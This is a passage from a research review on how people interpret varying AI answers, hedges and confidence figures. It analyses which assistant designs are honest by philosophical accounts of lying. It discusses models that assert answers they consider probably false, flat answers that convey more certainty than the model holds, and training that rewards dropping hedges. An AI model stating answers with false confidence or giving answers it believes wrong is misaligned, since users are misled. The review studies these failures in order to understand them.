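Seeing answers that disagreed doesn't seem to have made participants better at judging when to adopt the majority answer. They adopted it 71% of the time when it was right and 69% when it was wrong, although the second figure comes from only 16 people. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, which is a poor test when the same model wrote both. Another participant was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

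People also rated the AI's capacity lower when its passages disagreed, by about 0.16 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The researchers reported that comprehension rose by about 0.13 standard deviations. They measured it with three questions: one on the main answer, one on a detail that differed between the British and German passages, and one on a detail that all the passages shared. Disagreement improved scores on only the first two. Several participants said the disagreement had made them stop and compare what they were reading.

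The comprehension gain appeared among people who read two passages but not among those who read three. The researchers suggest that a manageable amount of difficulty encourages careful reading, which would explain why more text might not help.

The evidence that disagreement improves comprehension is weaker than it sounds. Without the adjustments, people who read conflicting passages scored about the same as those who read matching ones. One adjustment was for the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and others are wrong, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of that share.

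The researchers also resampled their data to imitate AI models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. The benefit of reading two passages instead of one grew as accuracy rose, even though at 98% almost every pair would agree. Something other than disagreement, such as reading the right answer twice, may therefore account for part of the benefit. The evidence that perceived capacity fell is more convincing, because the fall appeared with both two and three passages and participants gave reasons consistent with it. But that evidence comes from one question and from passages that an older model wrote in 2023.

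### Ten answers at once

Swoopes and colleagues showed people variation that comes directly from sampling. They generated answers with GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 and showed each of 19 participants a single answer, a set of ten, and another ten with similar passages highlighted. They told participants to imagine they had asked the same question ten times. Each participant worked on one of four questions, which covered the inventor of the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, the densities of Jupiter and Saturn, and advice on work-life balance.

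The number of answers had no significant effect on workload, trust or how human the model seemed. The study had only 19 participants, nearly all of them current students at one university, so it could have detected only large effects. The interviews are more useful, because they show how differently people can interpret the same kind of evidence.

On the logic puzzle, participants usually thought less of the model when its answers conflicted. One said that the disagreement made the model seem to have "no idea what it's talking about", and that a single answer would have seemed more trustworthy. Another concluded that the model was poor at logic but good at giving and summarising information.

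The puzzle also shows the danger of going with the most common answer. The task is to work out which of three people has an elder brother, and the right answer is Clarissa. In a set of ten answers reproduced in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest in her family. Some of the eight later contradict themselves. A reader who counted the opening sentences would have chosen Keira with some confidence, though they could have found the right answer by checking the reasoning.

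Participants reacted differently to the lightbulb question. One took the variety of facts in the ten answers as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable", but admitted that some of the facts might be false. The same person said that disagreement about something rare would reduce their trust. One participant who asked for advice trusted a larger set of answers more because it would always contain something they approved of.

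### Contradictions in use and within one answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. This was closer to ordinary use, because participants could send as many messages as they liked and saw a disagreement between answers only if one arose. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

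The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a claim that the last answer was wrong. In 44 of 47 tasks the participant's final answer stayed the same, and in the other three it went from wrong to right. Yet confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Participants' reasons for higher confidence included ChatGPT giving the same answer several times, and their reasons for lower confidence included it changing its answer.

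Noticing that an answer had changed sometimes helped. ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla's first car model came out in 2008, then gave the year as 2006. This led the participant to check individual facts over three more rounds of questions, and they arrived at the right answer. But they saw the disagreement only because they had already continued the conversation far enough for the answer to change.

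Kim and colleagues followed this with a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional assistant. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the assistant said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it didn't.

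With no explanation, they agreed with the wrong answer about 73% of the time, so the contradiction seems mainly to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. It may also have helped by revealing the answer, because anyone who compared the two populations could see that Brazil has only about half. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

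Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, removed that last problem by deliberately adding contradictions to both right and wrong answers. In August 2025, 604 people each answered eight factual questions. They agreed with the assistant 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect, though people agreed somewhat more often with wrong answers (80%) than with right ones (71%), perhaps because the researchers had chosen topics that few people know about.

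This is the best evidence that people treat inconsistency as a warning, but heeding the warning doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, and relying less on a right answer is a mistake. The main analysis doesn't test whether reliance fell less for right answers than for wrong ones.

The reaction also depended on what people thought a language model was. Some participants first watched a short video that presented language models as machines. When a response contradicted itself, their agreement fell from 87% to 57%, a larger drop than among the other participants. The video did not make them less trusting in general, since their average agreement across all responses was about the same as everyone else's.

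In both experiments, the contradiction was in a single response, where a careful reader could see both statements together. When answers vary across samples, each one can be coherent on its own. A user who gets 1871 on Monday and 1873 on Thursday has to remember the first date to notice the difference, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

### Doubt, incompetence or richness

A person who notices both dates could conclude that the model is unsure of this date, that it is bad at such questions, or that it knows a lot and has more than one answer to offer. In the composer example, the first conclusion is correct.

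Several findings are consistent with users taking varied answers as a sign that the AI is unsure. The participant who went back over Tesla's dates treated the change as a problem with particular facts, and the one who would distrust disagreement about something rare was also thinking about a certain kind of question. The readers who kept their own answer after seeing conflicting passages may have thought the AI was unsure, but they would have done the same if they had decided it was useless.

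There is more quantitative evidence that users take varying answers as a sign of incompetence, because Lee's participants rated the AI's capacity lower after conflicting passages. But neither Lee nor Swoopes nor Kim asked participants how sure they thought the model was of a particular answer. A future study could separate doubt from incompetence by showing people a disagreement on one question and then measuring how much they rely on the model for another. If people took the disagreement only as a sign that the model was unsure about the first question, their reliance on it for the second should hardly change.

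If many users do take varying answers as a sign of incompetence, developers have a reason to remove the variation besides improving accuracy. An assistant that always answered 1871 would look more capable than one with the same beliefs whose answers varied, but users would have no disagreement between answers to warn them when it was wrong.

Only two of the 19 people Swoopes and colleagues interviewed described variation as richness, so the evidence shows only that some people read it this way. That reading makes sense for advice, where several suggestions can all be good, and Google presented Bard's drafts in the same way. It is wrong for a birth year, because at least two of three different dates must be false.

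All of this evidence comes from people who saw the inconsistency, usually because researchers showed it to them, but most users never will. If one in 20 people who asked about the composer asked again in a new conversation, fewer than three in 100 of all those who asked would see two different years. The rest would see only one, in an answer that sounded certain.

Users who see the same answer several times often take it as a sign of confidence. When all ten of GPT-4's answers said that Jupiter is denser than Saturn, one participant concluded that the model was "very confident in its answers" and might be using a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google". The answers were correct, so trusting the model did no harm in this case.

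People also judge one another by consistency. Lawyers look for contradictions in what a witness has said on different occasions, and a friend who gives the same date every time sounds sure of it. The comparison with an assistant partly holds. A witness may repeat a story because they remember telling it, but a model in a new conversation normally has no record of its last answer, so it isn't repeating that answer in order to seem consistent.

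Ten matching answers from one model are weaker evidence than ten matching answers from independent sources, because the same training can cause the same mistake in every answer. A user who stops checking once the answers match may accept a mistake that the model has repeated.

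## What people conclude from hedges and confidence figures

A hedge is part of the first answer, so the user doesn't have to ask again to see it. But the user still has to judge how probable the answer is from a phrase like "likely" or "I'm not sure", and then either use the answer or check it. People interpret the same phrase as very different probabilities. Their judgments also depend on features of an answer that are unrelated to the model's confidence, such as its length.

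### From a phrase to a probability

Psychologists usually study probability words by asking people what number each one means. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret these words in health information. The table gives the review's pooled averages. Some ranges are missing because few of the studies reported individual readings.

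| Phrase | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0% and 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% and 62% | – |
| Probable | 70% | 66% and 74% | 20% and 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% | – |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% and 93% | 20% and 100% |

The average probabilities people assign to hedges look sensible, but individual readers can differ widely from them. If an assistant says a composer was "very likely" born in 1871, one reader may take this to mean a 95% chance and another a 50% chance.

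Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. The US intelligence agencies use 55–80%. An assistant that is 60% sure of the answer 1871 could call it "likely" under the US definition and at the bottom of NATO's range, but not under the other two definitions.

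*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 volunteers, who read sentences from intelligence reports and estimated what probability the writers meant. Their estimates averaged 73% for "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, and 29% for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points. They therefore agreed less about "unlikely", the kind of word an assistant would use for its weakest answers.

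When the text gave the official range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones rose from 32% to 66%. When readers had to click a link or hover over the phrase to see the same numbers, the overlap was only about 40%, and roughly half of them never looked.

What people mean by a word like "likely" also depends on the topic. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance of an avalanche may already seem high to someone deciding whether to ski, but nobody would call a birth year "likely" if it had a 10% chance of being correct.

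An individual reader may at least interpret a word like "likely" the same way each time. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reached that conclusion, although other studies dispute it. A regular user could then learn what "likely" means in an assistant's answers, provided that the assistant uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan's tests showed that models often don't when the task changes.

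Yeh and colleagues designed their rewriting system to store a spread of readings for each hedge instead of one probability, which allows for disagreement between readers. But they got the readings from language models, which may not understand hedges as people do.

To look for this kind of mismatch, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human readings of 115 phrases and used them to convert the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into probabilities. These probabilities predicted correct answers better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where they did worse than chance. The models also tended to use "possible" to express much less doubt than people read into it, so a user would trust those answers too little. The researchers gave the models a list of hedges to use, so the tests don't show how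 either model would hedge unprompted.

### What readers believe when nothing is hedged

For many years, AI assistants usually answered without hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only about 6% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When prompted to express one or the other, most of the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

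Those models are now out of date, but later ones showed the same tendency. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models still favoured decisive answers over expressing uncertainty and hedged little. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analysed five commercial models and found that their expressions of uncertainty depended heavily on the conversation and the subject. Neither finding shows how often assistants hedge in late 2026.

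Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to an unhedged answer, and that result is probably less dated. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. The participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both after confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" and after plain statements. After doubtful openings, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. An assistant that just says "1871" may therefore sound about as sure as one that says it is certain.

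*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its readers pick up. Participants saw a question with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Confidence figures calculated from the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 or 0.60. Participants who read the multiple-choice explanations also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. The token probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations mostly failed to convey.

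In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Their confidence rose with the stated certainty, but also with the length. People trusted answers with the longest explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than answers with no explanation, although they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.57). By the same logic, a fluent paragraph about the composer's childhood would make a wrong birth year more believable.

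Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones for all three models. This only simulates reliable hedging, because the hedges participants saw were, overall, unrelated to the model's confidence. People who learned that an assistant's hedges were reliable might benefit more.

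Better estimates did not lead to better answers, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants picked the model's option 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's option was right 39% of the time. A hedge can prompt people to look something up, but it helps them little if they have no other source to check.

### How hedges change reliance

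In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions for *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). All of them could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The fictional engine answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly.

One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

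| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

All four differences between first-person hedges and no hedges are statistically significant. None of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges is.

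In the group that saw first-person hedges, hedging reduced agreement with right answers only slightly, from 92% to 89%. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 56% to 48%. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 95% to 83% for right answers and from 67% to 52% for wrong ones.

A single impersonal hedge seems to have changed more minds than a single first-person one, although the first-person group did better overall. A likely reason is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. Even when the AI did not hedge, people in the first-person group accepted its wrong answers only 56% of the time, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. This explanation is tentative because the breakdown was exploratory and the figures come from separately fitted models.

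Random hedges made people more accurate because the AI was unreliable and people who distrusted it had a better source to consult. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, also saw participants check sources more after "I'm not sure", but their pilot study had only six participants.

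With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. A first-person hedge lowered agreement by 3.0 points on right answers and 8.4 points on wrong ones. If these effects stayed the same, hedging at random would raise accuracy only when the share of wrong answers, *e*, satisfied

$$8.4\,e > 3.0\,(1-e),$$

which means that more than about 26% of answers would have to be wrong. For impersonal hedges the threshold is about 43%. On questions like the composer's birth year, where the most likely answer is wrong 40% of the time, "I'm not sure" would pass this test. It would fail on answers that are right nine times out of ten. An accurate assistant therefore has to hedge selectively if its hedges are to help.

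### Experiments from 2026

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design for confidence figures. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.

The bar made no significant difference to agreement (66% with it, 67% without) or accuracy (62% with it, 66% without). If anything, people with the bar agreed less often with right answers (77% against 83%) and slightly more often with wrong ones (55% against 52%). They were also a little less confident in their own final answers.

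This study fairly tests the confidence figures that a 2024 model produces, but it doesn't show how people would respond to accurate ones. The researchers deliberately did not select for accurate confidence, and they note that models often stay overconfident when they are wrong. A bar that shows little uncertainty beside a wrong answer gives people no reason to reject it.

The same experiment included two displays that gave more detail about uncertainty, and both apparently made people less careful. Highlighting individual uncertain words raised agreement to 73%. When each step of the argument had its own figure, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, perhaps because the display felt like a substitute for checking.

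*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for hedges in words. Its 210 participants read a worker's reply to an instruction about placing a puzzle piece, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the worker was to have placed it correctly. When the reply was generic, they rated correct and incorrect placements the same on average. They rated correct placements 17 points higher than incorrect ones when the reply gave a more detailed description, and 28 points higher when it was hedged. Letting people see the puzzle board produced a similar difference of 27 points.

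An exploratory condition called "self-hedged" did much worse. Its replies sounded just as unsure as the other hedged ones, but right placements scored only 9 points higher than wrong ones. To help people tell right placements from wrong ones, hedges probably have to appear mainly where something is wrong.

### Objections to hedging

Developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers, and some evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues examined four public datasets of human preferences that developers use in training. Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.0% of the rejected answers and 4.5% of the preferred ones. The difference was small, but a reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and doubtful ones −1.86. A model trained to maximize those scores would soon stop saying "I'm not sure". The 2026 results above include no newer data on this preference,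 so it may have changed as people have become used to AI mistakes.

The preference also depends on how the assistant expresses its doubt. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, only first-person hedges made people want to use the system less, a reasonable reaction because the system was wrong half the time. Readers of health information often want numbers. Andreadis and colleagues found that majorities in 10 of 12 samples preferred them, alone or with words. Those numbers described medical risks, though, and people may feel differently about an assistant's numerical estimates of its own reliability.

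Users may also ignore hedges if they see them all the time. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers despite the standard notices that AI can make mistakes. But none of these experiments had an assistant hedge everything, so they don't show how quickly people would stop noticing the hedges.

People can learn to use selective hedges. Zhou and colleagues had three groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with Marvin, with feedback after each round. In one group, Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, and after about 20 rounds the players relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. In the second group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable after that, but players made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. In the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on,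 and players made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. False confidence seems to do more lasting damage than needless hedging, although the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring players.

Hedges can also get lost when someone copies an answer. Someone who needs a year for a concert programme may copy "1871" and leave out that the assistant was only about 60% sure. The experiments end once the participant has judged or used the answer, so they can't show how often this happens. Variation across samples is at least as easily lost, because a copied answer contains no trace of the other answers the model might have given. Since half of Wintle's readers ignored numbers behind a link, a doubt expressed in the same sentence as the year is probably a little more likely to be copied than a notice at the bottom of the screen.

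The last objection is that figures can look more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues give this as one reason many professionals prefer words. They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures such as "1/10" beside its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first, partly because readers might think someone had calculated the numbers scientifically, but they got used to the practice.

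The concern about false precision is justified for language models, because their figures are often coarse. A phrase with a range, such as "likely (55–80%)", avoids this problem, and readers in the bracket experiment understood this format much better than the phrase alone.

### Hedges compared with repeated answers

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same uncertainty both as stated confidence and as varying answers. The studies of hedges and confidence figures described here gave each person one answer per question, and the experiments that gave people several answers did not compare this with stating confidence.

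Comparing results across studies doesn't settle which signal affects agreement more. In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, agreement was 23 points lower when an answer contradicted itself. In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge lowered agreement by 6 points and an impersonal one by 14. But the two experiments used different questions and participants, and the contradictions were within a single answer rather than across several.

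People may interpret the two signals differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few gave more cynical reasons, such as avoiding liability. Ratings of the system's trustworthiness hardly changed. Lee's participants, by contrast, rated an AI's capacity lower after reading passages that disagreed. Hedges may therefore be a better way to make people doubt one answer without making the whole assistant look incompetent, although the two studies asked different questions.

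A fairly simple, direct test could compare three groups. The first would read that the composer was born in 1871 and that the assistant is about 60% sure. The second would read ten answers, six giving 1871, three 1873 and one 1878. The third would see both. The researchers would ask everyone how probable 1871 is, and then how much they trust the assistant on an unrelated question. The third group would be especially informative because its members might count the figure and the ten answers as two separate reasons for doubt, when both come from the same belief.

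## Which assistant is more honest

The four assistants in the composer example have the same beliefs and differ only in what they tell the user. Which is most honest depends on the standard of honesty. One standard is that an assistant should not assert more than it believes. A stricter one is that it should not leave people with a false impression, even without saying anything false. A third is that it should keep its internal state open to inspection, so that others can check what it says about that state.

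Philosophers developed the first two standards for people. The test here is whether a person with the same beliefs as the assistant would be honest in saying the same thing. This leaves open the separate question of whether a language model can lie at all.

### Asserting more than one believes

According to the philosopher Neri Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity*, most definitions of lying require the speaker to believe that what they assert is false. This leaves unclear whether someone is lying if they assert a claim they think is 60% or 30% likely to be true. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* gives the example of a politician who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the politician is 75% confident that this is true, he isn't lying, although he may mislead the journalist by sounding surer than he is. If he is 75% confident that it is false, he is lying, even though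 he thinks it could be true.

According to Marsili, a speaker lies by asserting something they consider more likely to be false than true. A narrower rule, covering only claims the speaker thinks are "probably" false, might excuse a politician who was 60% sure there were no weapons. A broader rule, covering every claim the speaker doesn't believe, would include people who have no opinion on the matter and speak anyway. Philosophers call that bullshit, and Marsili classes it as misleading. Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* gives the example of someone who makes a claim about chocolate cookies with only 25% confidence in it, which is close to the model's 30% for 1873.

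By this test, the fixed and flat assistant doesn't lie, because it considers 1871 more likely right than wrong. The varying and flat assistant lies in four conversations out of ten, when it answers 1873 or 1878. Someone who collects many of its answers can learn a lot about its beliefs, but it gives some users an answer it thinks is probably wrong.

The fixed and flat assistant passes only because the model is 60% confident in its answer, which is more than half. If the model's beliefs were 40%, 35% and 25%, the assistant would lie to everyone by giving the most likely year, which it would believe was probably wrong. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai may be lies of this kind, since a model with no idea of the date should give each one well under a 1% chance. One could also say that the model had no opinion, in which case its answers were closer to bullshit.

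*Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) replaces the dividing line with a scale, and defines the degree of lying as the difference between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief. If a flat answer counts as 100%, the fixed and flat assistant has a gap of 0.4. The varying and flat assistant has a gap of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on which year it gives, with an average of 0.54. The hedged assistants have no gap. This measure is close to the faithfulness formula, but it compares the words with the belief itself instead of with repeated answers, so the fixed and flat assistant no longer gets a perfect score.

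Marsili doubts that overstating and understating confidence by the same amount are equally insincere. Suppose someone is 75% confident, and that "certainly" expresses 100% confidence and "perhaps" 50%. Both words are off by 25 points, but people tend to find "certainly" more insincere. Marsili attributes this to "certainly" committing the speaker more strongly to the claim. For the sake of honesty, then, an assistant that can't match its wording exactly to its confidence should understate its confidence rather than overstate it.

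Jung also discusses a rival account, on which a lie has to leave the listener with worse beliefs than before. Suppose a user starts with almost no confidence in any particular year, then fully accepts the year the assistant gives, which has a probability *p* of being right. The user's expected squared error about whether the composer was born in that year goes from about *p* to 1 − *p*. For 1871 it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but for 1873 it rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The user ends up worse off exactly when the answer is more likely false than true, which is the same dividing line as Marsili's. The accounts disagree about other lies, such as bald-faced ones that nobody believes, but they agree about the flat assistants.

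### Leaving a false impression

The fixed and flat assistant misleads the user about 1871 without lying, since it says nothing that the model treats as false. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on a plain statement about as readily as on one that began "I'm certain it's". Someone who asks once will therefore probably come away much more than 60% sure.

Changing how confident a person is can itself be deception. Marsili describes a lottery winner who is about to post his ticket to the correct address. A thief suggests a different address, hoping only to make him unsure enough to go and check, and plans to steal the ticket in the meantime. Marsili argues that this is deception because the thief wants to make the winner less certain. An unhedged answer has the opposite effect, making the user more certain than the model is. The assistant has no plan to exploit anyone, but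 a developer who knows how people read unhedged answers can foresee this effect.

The assistant that varies its answers but states each one flatly misleads each user in the same way, and often gives them a less likely year. Wagner and Abend (2026) give a starker example in *Express Your Doubts*, citing a survey in which about 10% of American adults believed that the Earth is flat. If a model sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion, it would tell about one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. That user wouldn't learn that most people disagree, because the answers vary only across conversations.

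Variation also makes a bad answer easier to excuse. *Lying more or less* points out that partial lies, in which the speaker only leans towards thinking the claim is false, are easier to deny than outright lies. A developer who received a complaint about the answer 1878 could truthfully reply that most users get 1871.

The varying and hedged assistant can mislead users even though it attaches the right figure to every year. A listener normally assumes that a speaker who names one year is naming their best candidate. A user who reads "The birth year is 1878, but I'm only about 10% sure" is therefore likely to think that no other year is more probable, when the model gives 1871 six times the probability. Four users in ten get a message like this.

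The fixed and hedged assistant does best here. It leaves out 1873 and 1878, so the user doesn't know which years make up the other 40%, but it suggests nothing false about those years.

### Keeping the doubt open to inspection

The order changes under the third standard. An investigator who asks the varying and flat assistant a hundred times can reconstruct its three beliefs fairly well, while the fixed and flat assistant reveals nothing no matter how often it is asked. The fixed and hedged assistant states its 60% at once, but the investigator can't check that figure against its repeated answers because they are always the same. With the varying and hedged assistant, the investigator can compare the stated figures with the frequencies, and a mismatch would show a problem with one of them.

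| Assistant | Does it assert more than it believes? | Impression on someone who asks once | What repeated questions reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hedged | No | Accurate but incomplete | The same stated 60% |
| Varying and flat | Yes, and it lies in 40% of conversations by Marsili's test | Much too certain, sometimes of an unlikely year | All three beliefs |
| Fixed and flat | Yes, though not enough to be a lie | Too certain | Nothing |
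| Varying and hedged | No | In 40% of conversations, that no other year is more likely | All three beliefs, with stated figures to check against them |

The first two standards protect the person who asks, and the third mainly helps people who test assistants. That is a good reason to give the first two priority when judging what an assistant should tell a user. The third still matters because users have little reason to trust a stated confidence of 60% if nobody can check it.

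### The case for stating confidence

Wagner and Abend argue that how often an assistant gives an answer shouldn't be taken as a measure of how strongly it believes that answer. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 70% of the time. A language model could continue a sentence about the toss the way people usually write, which they call distribution estimation. Its answers would then reflect the habits of its training text, and models tend to write "heads" too often even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. The model could instead try to predict the next toss, which they call response prediction, but the best prediction is heads every time. Neither approach gives the user the 70% figure, so the model has to state the probability.

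A model that drew its predictions at the believed rates would be right less often. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of answer *i* and the beliefs are calibrated, the loss of accuracy compared with always giving the likeliest answer is

$$\max_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

For the composer, the loss is 60% − 46%, or 14 points. For the coin, it is 12 points, because always predicting heads is right 70% of the time, while drawing each prediction at random with the coin's own odds is right 58% of the time. With two options, the loss is largest, at 12.5 points, when the likelier one has a probability of 75%. With many options, it can approach 25 points, when one answer has a probability of 50% and the rest is divided among many others. There is no loss when every answer is equally likely, so a model with no idea of someone's birthday is no less accurate if it picks a date at random.

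Stating a probability avoids this conflict between accuracy and openness. Wagner and Abend point out that even an agent that cares only about accuracy can report its true probability, because that report is the accurate answer to a question about the probability.

Wagner and Abend use this argument against the 2024 faithfulness paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. Suppose one model answers a question with the date "March 22, 1958" and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If both aim for accuracy and have no better candidate, both should give that date every time. How often a model gives the date then doesn't indicate how sure it is, and Wagner and Abend call it a category error to expect the two to match. On this view, an assistant that always gives the same date and hedges is behaving correctly, and a score that penalizes it for hedging measures the wrong thing.

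The argument is convincing for assistants that developers have trained to give correct answers, but it doesn't cover every model. Wagner and Abend themselves describe an exception. If the people who wrote the training text knew the outcome and always reported it faithfully, a model that imitates them perfectly will give each outcome as often as it occurs. Birth years come fairly close to this, since most people who write one down have looked it up. A pretrained model that writes 1871 in 60% of its answers is then unsure what an informed writer would put, which is much the same as being unsure of the year. This would help explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found the answers of pretrained models to be mostly calibrated.

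The match fails when writers copy each other's mistakes or leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that bananas are yellow.

They also concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, but they argue that this comes from limits in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve, and not from a flaw in the method. That is a fair argument about what developers should aim for. But if the figure today's model produces is much too high, the hedged assistant still misleads users, though less than an assistant that answers without hedging.

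### The case for keeping variation

A developer can train a model to state any confidence figure, because the figure is just more text. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to sound uncertain without reflecting its actual uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Such an assistant might say "60% sure" about every minor composer, including those it knows well. The frequencies of its different answers seem harder to fake, because they come directly from the probabilities that produce the answers.

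But training can also distort how often a model gives each answer. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compared OpenAI's original davinci model with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 usually favoured one number strongly, often 97, giving it a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. It still favoured particular numbers when the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, so the frequency of its answers was no longer a good guide to what it had learned about dice. Janus remarks that the model seemed to be simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter.

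Defenders of variation can reply that two imperfect signals are better than one because an investigator can compare them. Testing whether "60% sure" means 60% requires many questions with known answers, but anyone can compare an assistant's stated confidence with how often it gives each answer, even on questions that nobody can answer yet. This comparison is no longer possible when the answers stop varying. That is a good reason for developers to preserve the original distribution where investigators can examine it, though not a good reason to send users random answers.

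A fixed answer hides the alternatives, but a varying answer also hides them from anyone who asks only once. An assistant can avoid this by naming the other years. This works better than drawing at random even for a user who wants several attempts. If the user can check each year in an archive and asks again after a wrong one, three independent draws include the right year only 79% of the time, because the assistant often repeats a year. An assistant that gives its years in order of probability covers all three in three attempts.

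A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post based on a 2022 paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, argues more generally that if several attempts are useful, developers can reward the model for succeeding where its earlier attempts failed, which doesn't require randomness. But the model has to be able to list its alternatives, and Kirchhof and colleagues found that models described their own distributions poorly unless they drew samples first. The model may therefore still need to sample to find the alternatives, even if the user sees only the finished list.

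A fixed assistant also gives every user the same error. If 1,000 people ask about the composer, the fixed and flat assistant has a 60% chance of being right for all of them and a 40% chance of being wrong for all of them. The varying assistant is right for about 600, 300 or 100 people, depending on the true year, so some people always get the right answer. On average, though, it misinforms 540 people, while the fixed assistant misinforms 400.

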